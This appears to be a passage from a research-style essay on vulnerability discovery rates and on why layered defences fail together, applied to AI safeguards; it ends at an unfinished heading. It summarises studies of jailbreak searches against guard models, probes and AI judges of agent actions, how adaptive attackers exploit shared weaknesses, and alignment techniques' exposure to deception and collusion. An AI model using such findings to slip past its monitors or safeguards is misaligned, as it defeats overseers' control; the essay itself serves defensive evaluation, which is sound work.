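Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for evidence that years of repairs had made flaws scarcer, using 1,391 flaws from ICAT, a US government index. If a program is running out of flaws, people should report fewer of them over time. Rescorla found no significant decline in any of four systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. Pooling all the flaws did show a decline, but pooling exaggerates it because recent programs haven't existed long enough for anyone to find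 old flaws in them. Even taking the pooled decline at face value, it took about two and a half years to find half the flaws.

Rescorla also pointed out that publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw, while many users are slow to install the fix. Publishing lowers the expected harm only if

p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

The chance that an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw is p. Secret harm is the harm attackers do while few people know about the flaw, and public harm is the harm they do after it is published. If public harm is 100 and secret harm is 20, publishing does more good than harm only if p exceeds 83%. If the stock of flaws is effectively infinite, p is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good. This objection is weaker for an AI company that runs its models on its own servers, because it can often fix a flaw without telling anyone.

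The study didn't find a decline, but that doesn't show there was none. ICAT often didn't record which versions of a program had a flaw, so Rescorla had to estimate when many of the flaws first appeared. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security.

Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 flaws in OpenBSD, of which 87 were already in the version released in May 1998. Reports of those old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of that period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the data estimated that the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to 42 over the period, and that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws by the end.

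The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. The old OpenBSD flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, similar to Rescorla's most favourable estimate. Ozment and Schechter had better data and give good evidence that the number of remaining flaws shrinks, at least in a carefully maintained program. But neither study could measure how hard people were looking for flaws, so a fall in reports might partly reflect a loss of interest. And in the 100-flaw example, fixing 68 flaws still leaves the attacker a way in 86% of the time.

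New code also adds flaws. The other 53 OpenBSD flaws entered the code after the first version in the study. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable over time, although their developers were not necessarily writing safer code.

If new code adds ten flaws a year and developers fix a fifth of the existing flaws each year, the total settles at 50. Doubling the repair rate lowers it to 25. The flaws would run out only if developers stopped adding new ones.

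### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study, uses rare data from a private group that develops exploits. The data cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all written for zero-days, which are flaws with no public fix. After a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. According to CyberScoop, the figure was 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years. Rescorla's most favourable estimate implies that people find about 22% of flaws within a year.

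The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, and half of those in the survival analysis lasted more than about five years. If each exploit's lifespan is independent of the others', a group that started with five exploits and never looked for more would have a 97% chance of still having at least one that worked after five years, the same chance as after 50 fixes in the invented example.

These figures come from one group, which had reason to prefer flaws that others were unlikely to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the study measures how often flaws become public, which is not quite what critics of government stockpiles want to know. Two attackers could secretly hold the same flaw for years without the overlap appearing in the data. The 5.7% is therefore better evidence of how slowly public repairs reduce one attacker's stock than of how much attackers' stocks overlap.

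### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made searching for flaws much faster. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public. In the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions before with an earlier model. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (Miller, 2026) reports that the finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which would have been present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

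Fixing has not kept up. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from the dashboard Anthropic maintains for open-source software (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known patches | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

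The share of reports with a patch doubled to 12%, but the number of reports without a patch tripled. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The counts are disputed. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was withholding details and that almost none of the flaws had a patch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that totals in different parts of Anthropic's records didn't match. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Some reports also went to maintainers without an outside check, so the backlog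 probably includes false alarms.

Finding more flaws doesn't necessarily mean that the searcher is better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

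Epoch AI's review describes a program that seems to be running out of flaws to find. People and several AI tools had already searched curl, a widely used program for transferring data, before a new model, Mythos Preview, examined it and found one low-severity flaw. Repeated searching may therefore exhaust what current tools can find in a single program, although a better tool could still find more.

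The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how a better searcher can change the value of an old fix. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed the bugs in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, researchers at the security group Calif used AI to write working exploits. Fixing the bugs in 2024 would have prevented a worldwide emergency, though the fix would have seemed almost worthless at the time.

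Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, reports that Calif made its discovery in August through an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to restricted security models. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until patches were ready, but the secrecy broke down at the end. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that security firms saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the patches came out. Defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacking, according to Whittaker.

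AI may also make different searchers more likely to find the same flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it. Garrity found 18 flaws that other people had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If attackers and defenders increasingly use similar tools, RAND's 5.7% is probably too low for flaws those tools can find.

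The more overlap there is between the flaws that defenders and attackers find, the more valuable each fix is and the more dangerous each delay. Suppose a tool can find 90 of the 100 flaws in the example. A developer who runs it first and fixes all 90 leaves nothing for an attacker with the same tool, but one who fixes only 12 leaves 78. On the 2026 evidence, faster discovery helps defenders finish where the code's owner can fix flaws about as quickly as it finds them. In much open-source software, repairs are too slow for that, and attackers with similar tools would have plenty of other flaws to use.

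### Removing a whole class of flaws

Developers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the part of memory it should be using. Some programming languages prevent most of these errors automatically. Moving a program to one of these languages removes most of its memory errors, including those nobody has found, and reduces the number that future code adds.

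The RAND data contain a possible example. Flaws that the group found in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year. Ablon and Bogart suggest that new protections from 2011 blocked these flaws and led the group's researchers to change their techniques. The researchers found substitutes, but learning a new technique probably takes more work than finding another flaw of a familiar kind.

Suppose 70 of the 100 flaws are memory errors and the developer fixes them all. An attacker who knows five flaws of any kind still has a way in 84% of the time, the same as after 70 random fixes. But an attacker whose five known flaws are all memory errors has no way in, whereas 70 random fixes would leave that attacker an 84% chance.

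The share of flaws that belong to one class varies between programs. About two-thirds of the flaws with published standard identifiers on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, but *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs*, an informal analysis, found that most security bugs in OpenBSD had other causes. Counting reports can also understate the benefit of broad protections. Ozment and Schechter note that OpenBSD's developers added safeguards that made memory errors less harmful without reducing their number.

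### Do learned models have a stock of flaws?

An AI model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, so a developer can't remove a weakness by correcting a line of code. A developer can train the model to refuse a harmful request, but people can word that request in a practically unlimited number of ways. If each wording counts as a flaw, this is Rescorla's case of an infinite stock of flaws. An attacker is very unlikely to use any one particular wording, so blocking only that wording has almost no value.

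However, flaws should probably be counted by kind of weakness rather than by individual wording, and there may be far fewer kinds than wordings. Training a model to resist one wording may also make it resist similar ones, and attackers often share and reuse tricks that work.

Two teams can estimate how many kinds of weakness a model has by searching independently and comparing what they find. If one team finds 20 kinds, the other finds 30, and six are found by both, the estimated total is 20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100. If only one is found by both, the estimate is 600. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams find mainly the easy weaknesses, and it depends on how they decide whether two weaknesses are the same kind. Retraining can also introduce new weaknesses, so an estimate for one version of a model may not apply to the next.

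In AI control, developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by limiting what the model can reach. If a system has no network connection, it can't send data over the network, however someone words a request and whatever the system is trying to do. Such a limit prevents a class of failures without requiring developers to list the model's weaknesses, but it also makes the system less useful. The software that enforces the limit may have flaws too, but developers can find and patch them as they would in other software.

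## Why do layers of defence fail together?

The software that enforces a limit can have flaws of its own, so developers usually stack several safeguards on each route, a practice engineers call defence in depth. The best-known picture of it is the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason proposed to explain system failures such as medical mishaps. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes each barrier as a slice of cheese whose weaknesses are holes that open and close at random. Harm occurs only when the holes in all the slices happen to line up.

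If layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply, so two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases together miss only 1%. Dung and Mai give a larger example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times, far less often than a single technique that fails 1% of the time. But if the ten always fail on the same occasions, the chance that they all fail is still 10%.

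For two layers, the exact formula is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 when a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, 1 when both miss exactly the same cases, and negative when each tends to catch what the other misses.

| Correlation r | Both layers miss 10% | Both layers miss 1 in 1,000 |
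|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |

A weak correlation between layers matters much more when each layer rarely misses. A correlation of 0.05 raises the joint miss rate by about half in the first pair and fiftyfold in the second.

The joint miss rate can't exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, so r can't reach 1 when the rates differ. In the four-route example, suppose someone calculated the 5% for route D by multiplying miss rates of 10% and 50%. If the second layer misses everything the first misses, the true figure is 10%, the same as for route C. Yet r is only 0.33, which might look reassuring.

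### A shared component

The most obvious reason layers fail together is that they depend on the same thing. The Goldsboro bomb, for example, lost three safety mechanisms in one accident. Nuclear engineers call such events common-cause failures, which the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes".

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate their effect. It assumes that a common cause disables every component in a group at once, and it ignores coincidences between separate breakdowns, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*. If each component fails with probability p, and a share β of its failures come from the common cause, then

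chance that all the components fail ≈ β × p

Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands and β is 10%. Adding a second pump lowers the chance of having no working pump to 1 in 10,000, not the 1 in a million you would get by multiplying the two pumps' failure rates. A third pump would help very little, as would maintenance that prevents only breakdowns affecting one pump at a time. Removing the common cause would help much more. When p is small, β is nearly equal to r.

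Software can share components less visibly. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two checks on data from a satellite catalogue. Both imported the same set of constants, so they always interpreted a status code the same way, even when that interpretation was wrong. Someone had inferred the codes' meanings from the data without reading the catalogue's definitions. A second pass over the data revealed the errors, but it took place only because the results "felt thin". Two AI monitors that read the same activity log have a similar weakness, because neither can flag an action missing from the log.

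### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers with no component in common can still fail together, because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that different people write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programs picked at random,

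P(both fail) − P(one fails)² = (average of θ²) − (average of θ)² = variance of θ

The variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so failures are independent only if practically all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They compare the programs to two coins that don't affect each other but are always tossed under the same condition. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

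The gap can be much larger for safeguards. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy to catch and 10% are hard, and two layers perform equally well:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer misses | 2% | 82% | 10% |
| Both layers miss | 0.04% | 67.2% | 6.8% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 6.8%, with r = 0.64. Nearly all the joint misses are hard cases. Getting the joint rate below 1% would take twelve such layers.

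The value of improving a layer therefore depends on which cases the improvement covers. The next table changes only the second layer.

| Second layer | Its own miss rate | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 10% | 6.8% |
| Catches every easy case | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Misses 64% of hard cases instead of 82% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Misses 20% of easy and hard cases alike | 20% | 2.0% |
| Misses 11% of easy cases and 1% of hard ones | 10% | 0.3% |

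The layer's own score improves equally in the second and third rows, but the change in the third row reduces the joint rate about forty times as much. A developer who judged layers only by their overall miss rates would reject the layer in the fourth row, although it would cut the joint rate by more than two-thirds. In the last row, each layer tends to catch what the other misses, so together they do better than independent layers would.

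### Programs that different people wrote

Engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program, the versions would fail independently. The computer would run them all and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, who did not discuss the project among themselves, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on the same million random tests.

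Six of the programs never failed, and the rest passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

In one pair with strong overlap, a program from Virginia failed 323 of the million tests, and a program from California failed all 323 too. The Californian program failed only 936 tests in total, so if the two had failed independently, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures. For this pair, r is 0.59.

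All the common faults in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared university course can't explain the pattern. The students also gave "surprisingly similar" reports of which parts were most difficult. But the same mistake did not always lead to the same failures. Four programs wrongly treated comparing the cosines of angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, but this caused simultaneous failures on only eight tests.

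Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't prove voting useless. The programs they studied were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five coding agents, 23 underlying models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, against a prediction of 115. In 121 of the 210 pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

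Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all groups of three. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of all individual failures, and the others usually outvoted it. The worst groups still failed 419 tests, and the average group would have failed less than once if failures had been independent. Diversity protected well against one bad program but much less against a mistake that many programs shared.

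Voting also differs from a stack in which any layer can stop an attempt. If most programs get a case wrong, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Adding a layer to a stack can't raise the joint miss rate unless the new layer interferes with the others, although it may add costs and false alarms.

Testing can't easily show that layers fail independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and a rate of 1 in a million takes about 4.6 million. Multiplying two layers' 1 in 1,000 rates to get 1 in a million assumes that the layers are independent, and confirming that would take roughly as many tests as confirming the 1 in a million rate directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification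 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, likewise conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare.

Keeping teams apart also has drawbacks. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used diverse software on several aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing reasoned that diversity would restrict communication between software and system engineers, which it considered an important defence against errors in the requirements.

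### Attackers who look for what the layers share

In the Swiss cheese model, holes line up by chance. An attacker can look for places where they already line up. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, illustrate the difference with the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find websites. The servers are meant to keep the service running if at least one survives. How much the other twelve add depends on the threat:

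- Local fires and hardware faults at different sites are nearly independent, so they are very unlikely to disable all 13.
- An attacker who must guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times as much effort as for one.
- If all the servers have the same software flaw, breaking into the other twelve takes little extra effort.
- If corrupting one server can subvert the whole group, each extra server gives the attacker another way in. In the terms used for routes, the servers are then in series instead of in parallel.

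A joint miss rate measured on ordinary cases can therefore be a poor guide to how often an attack will succeed. In the example with easy and hard cases, an attacker who can recognise the hard ones will use only those, and 67% of attempts will get past both layers instead of 6.8%. The layers miss hard cases independently, so r is zero within them, and the attempts succeed because both layers are weak there. Improving either layer on easy cases won't stop any of these attempts, but reducing one layer's misses on hard cases from 82% to 64% will lower the share that get past both layers by 15 percentage points.

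The best defence, in Littlewood and Strigini's account, is "tailored diversity", which means making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Using different suppliers or methods may help, but it offers no guarantee that the layers will have different weaknesses. Developers therefore need to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack. If at least one layer performs equally well against every attack within a type, then

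joint miss rate = Σ (share of attacks of type i) × (first layer's miss rate on i) × (second layer's miss rate on i)

If nobody can show that this condition holds, a developer can use the smaller of the two miss rates, instead of their product, as an upper limit on how often both layers miss. For the complementary layers in the last row of the earlier table, the limit is 1.9%. A developer could defend that figure without assuming independence, but only for the assumed mix of attacks, which an attacker can change.

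### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai asked how far this problem affects AI alignment. They compared seven techniques:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and AI feedback uses another model's ratings.
- Weak-to-strong training has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model.
- In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
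- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals.
- Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results.

The table gives their judgement of which techniques are prone to each of seven conditions that could make them fail. Emergent misalignment is when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely.

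| Technique | Costs too much to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Outputs hard to check | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
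| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The first three techniques need few resources and have almost the same weaknesses, so Dung and Mai think relying on them alone is very risky. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair because the only weakness they share is dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai recommend research on whether the two can work together. They also argue that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. This can be right because the layer that misses 20% of every kind of case still catches 80% of the kind that the other layers miss.

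These entries are conceptual judgements, and Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". Some entries don't match the paper's text. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. One could measure shared failures by running two safeguards on the same attacks and counting the attacks that both miss, as some tests of AI safeguards now do.

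Even if every entry were right, the number of weaknesses two techniques share wouldn't measure how strongly their failures are correlated. In the easy-and-hard example, a single shared weakness causes nearly all the joint misses. Five shared weaknesses might matter less if the conditions behind them were very rare. Techniques with no shared weakness can also fail together if two different conditions occur at once. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share none in the table, but developers might find Scientist AI too expensive to adopt while early deception defeats representation engineering.

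Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and other control measures, but they consider them promising additions because they work so differently. This difference makes a control layer more attractive in principle, but it doesn't show that a particular monitor catches what training misses.

### When is another layer a poor choice?

OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that a sufficiently capable attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. Installing more consumer firewalls and antivirus programs, for example, won't stop a government that has zero-day exploits. More layers also make a system harder to understand and give attackers more parts to exploit, and money and staff time spent on one layer aren't available for another. OscarD still accepts the usual case for spreading resources across layers. Work on any one layer eventually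 brings diminishing returns, and even a weak layer may delay an attacker or raise an alarm.

In a reply, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children lined up in front of a tank. Each child has a 100% miss rate, so adding more children doesn't help. Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers use the Swiss cheese model to explain why even a very good barrier needs a backup, not to choose between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD agreed that many strong layers would be ideal but said that limited budgets still force a choice.

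The correlation formula can help with that choice. Suppose the same money buys either one layer that misses 3% of cases or two that miss 10% each. If the two layers fail independently, they are the better purchase, because together they miss only 1% of cases. Once r exceeds 0.22, the single layer is better. At the r of 0.64 from the easy-and-hard example, it misses less than half as many cases as the pair. If an attacker uses only hard cases, the developer would need to know the single layer's miss rate on those cases, which may differ from its 3% average.

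OscarD applies the same reasoning to safety cases. To show that a superintelligent AI is aligned, OscarD would prefer one strong argument, with every step open to checking by people, over several vaguer ones. OscarD admits that such arguments are rare, and even a strong one may contain an unnoticed flaw. A second argument is therefore still useful, as long as it doesn't rest on the same mistaken assumption.

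## What does one more AI safeguard add when the whole stack is measured?

A developer choosing between one strong layer and two weaker ones needs to know how often the weaker ones miss the same cases. Testers usually try each AI safeguard on its own, which can't show this. When several researchers tested whole stacks in 2026, an extra layer sometimes removed most of the remaining risk and sometimes none of it. A few layers disrupted ordinary work more than they disrupted attacks.

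### Rule lists and AI judges

An AI agent acts through software tools, for example by running commands or changing files. Companies often check each action before it runs. A rule layer compares the text of the action with a list of forbidden patterns, while an AI judge is a language model that decides whether the action is dangerous. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested one rule layer with 174 rules and four AI judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which were labelled as actions the safeguards should block.

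| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 cases) |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 cases) |

Adding a second judge to the first halves the miss rate. Adding the rule layer instead cuts the miss rate by almost 90%, even though the rule layer is less accurate on its own than the second judge.

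Yang expresses this as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", meaning the number of independent layers that would give the measured joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. Each judge misses 10.5%, so g is 10.5% and n is ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105), or about 1.3. The two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. For the rule layer and the judge, g is 11.9% and n is 2.06, equivalent to about two independent layers.

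A high n doesn't always mean the second layer is useful. Suppose one layer misses 1% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The second layer adds nothing, but g is 7.1% and n is 1.74. Yang therefore reports each value of n beside the lowest value possible given the layers' miss rates.

A safeguard can also refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The figures so far count referrals as caught. Counting them as missed reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time against the judge that referred the most. The human reviewer is in effect another layer with its own miss rate. Which way of counting is right depends on that rate, and Yang had no data on it.

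With referrals counted as misses, any two of the four judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and all four together were worth 1.65. A rule layer with one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies made little difference. When Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it overlapped with the American judges about as much as they overlapped with each other.

The next table uses the same strict count to show the effect of adding one more layer to three judges made by one company. Together, those three judges let through 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 5.7%.

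| Added layer | Its own miss rate | How many of the 32 it catches | Joint miss rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge from another company | 9.8% | 13 | 3.4% |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 28 | 0.7% |
| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 28 | 0.7% |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 5.4% |

The extra rules, which cover cloud computing services, cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, from 78 to 62. They added nothing to the stack because the judges had already caught every case that the new rules caught. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have reported good progress even though the stack had not improved. The crude list of 50 patterns caught two cases that all three judges had missed, although it performs very poorly by itself.

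Yang doesn't conclude that every stack needs a rule list. The rule layer missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from areas that the standard rules don't cover. On 558 risky commands collected by another team, it missed 77%, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. The overlap between the rule layer's misses and a judge's on those commands was only about halfway between complete overlap and what independence would produce. The good result in the first table is also uncertain, because seven joint misses out of 560 are compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang reports that the tests found no link between the misses of rules and judges, but the tests didn't establish that they are independent.

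A layer's miss rate can also change without any decision by the developer. In 50 of one judge's 112 batches, the supplier used an older version of the model than Yang had requested, and usually only a field in the log showed the change. Versions can differ a great deal. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 under somewhat different test conditions. The older version also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one. The overlap between layers varied much less than the miss rates.

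All these figures are averages over a fixed set of actions that nobody had adapted to get past the safeguards, so they aren't worst-case figures. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. If the judge still missed 10.5% of such actions, the joint miss rate would rise from 1.3% to 10.5%, and the rule layer would add no protection against that attacker.

### The same behaviours, the same prompts or the whole stack

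When an attacker adapts, it becomes harder to say what it means for two safeguards to fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that researchers often treat as one:

- Do the same harmful behaviours get past both safeguards when the attacker tailors a prompt to each?
- Do both safeguards miss the same prompts when they receive identical ones?
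- How often does an attacker beat the whole stack running together?

A developer wants to know how often attacks get past the whole stack, but can't work this out from tests in which the attacker faces each safeguard separately, because a prompt tailored to one safeguard may be easy for another to catch. For the same reason, these tests can't provide the miss rates on identical prompts that are required by the formula combining miss rates with a correlation.

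Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B. They then used an automated search to try to get each model to produce 100 harmful behaviours, with three independent runs. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe. The others included two filters for unusual text and two probes, which are small classifiers applied to the protected model's internal activity.

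The six weaker safeguards seemed to share many weaknesses on Vicuna largely because some behaviours are easier to get out of that model, whatever safeguard is used. For any two of the six, the correlation between the behaviours that got through was between 0.49 and 0.65. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguards, the correlation between runs averaged 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above this baseline. Adjusting for how easily the undefended model produced each behaviour reduced the average correlation among the six from 0.59 to 0.17.

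This shows that a high correlation between two safeguards may come more from the model and the list of requests than from the safeguards, and that researchers need a run without any safeguards to tell the difference. It doesn't show that the safeguards are independent.

The results of the test with identical prompts could be misread in a similar way. One filter and one probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, so they had a perfect correlation, which could be mistaken for a serious shared weakness. Two more of the seven safeguards blocked hardly any prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

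A safeguard can block many prompts and still have almost no marginal value. On Llama 2, one of the probes blocked 514 of the 800 prompts (64%) but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found the same problem in how researchers report refusals. When a protected model turns down a harmful request, the refusal may come from the guard or from the model's own training, but researchers usually credit the guard with both. The paper measures one guard's share of the refusals separately. The share was 0% when the request reached the model in a form that the guard didn't read, 41% to 45% when the guard read what the attacker had sent, and 99% when the guard was shown the plain request behind a disguised one, which no guard in real use could see. Even a correctly measured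 share isn't the guard's marginal value, because the model might have refused some of the requests that the guard blocked first.

To find the marginal value, someone has to attack the stack with and without the layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for Vicuna allow this comparison:

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model only | 3% | 26% |
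| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

A developer who already had the guard model would gain almost nothing from the other six. The attack success rate fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference well within chance, while refusals of harmless requests more than tripled. (The harmless requests were deliberate counterparts of the harmful ones, so the rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower.)

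Testing the safeguards one at a time would not have revealed either result. In 47% of attempts, the attacker could get the behaviour past each of the six weaker safeguards separately, so a developer might expect the six together to let through 47%, but they let through 57%. Similarly, for 60 of the 100 harmless requests, at least one of the seven safeguards refused when tested alone. The whole stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or the way the model answers it, so the others receive different inputs than when tested alone.

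### A guard worth 71 points or 3

The guard model's excellent score also depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment with a different kind of automated search, which tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. This search did worse than the first against the undefended model and six of the safeguards, but the guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19%.

| | First attack | Second attack | Both attacks tried |
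|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the guard | 74% | 22% | 76% |
| Success with the guard | 3% | 19% | 21% |
| Value of the guard | 71 points | 3 points | 55 points |

The guard's measured value against the second attack alone is too small to distinguish from zero. The last column is the most useful for a safety case because an adaptive attacker can try both attacks. The guard is still worth having in that case, but the remaining risk is about seven times what was measured with the first attack alone. A longer search of the second kind might raise that risk further.

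A third kind of attack could therefore change how a developer would rank the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a safeguard's strength and its overlap with others depend on the combination of stack, attacker and model, and that a figure quoted without all three can't be applied to another setting.

The results come from old, small models and single-message attacks, and an automated grader decided most of the outcomes. The method also becomes worse at showing what each safeguard contributes as defences get stronger. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, the search succeeded only 15% of the time without safeguards. The baseline correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 across pairs of runs, too unstable to use for comparison, and all seven safeguards together let through none of 300 attempts.

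### Defences that get in each other's way

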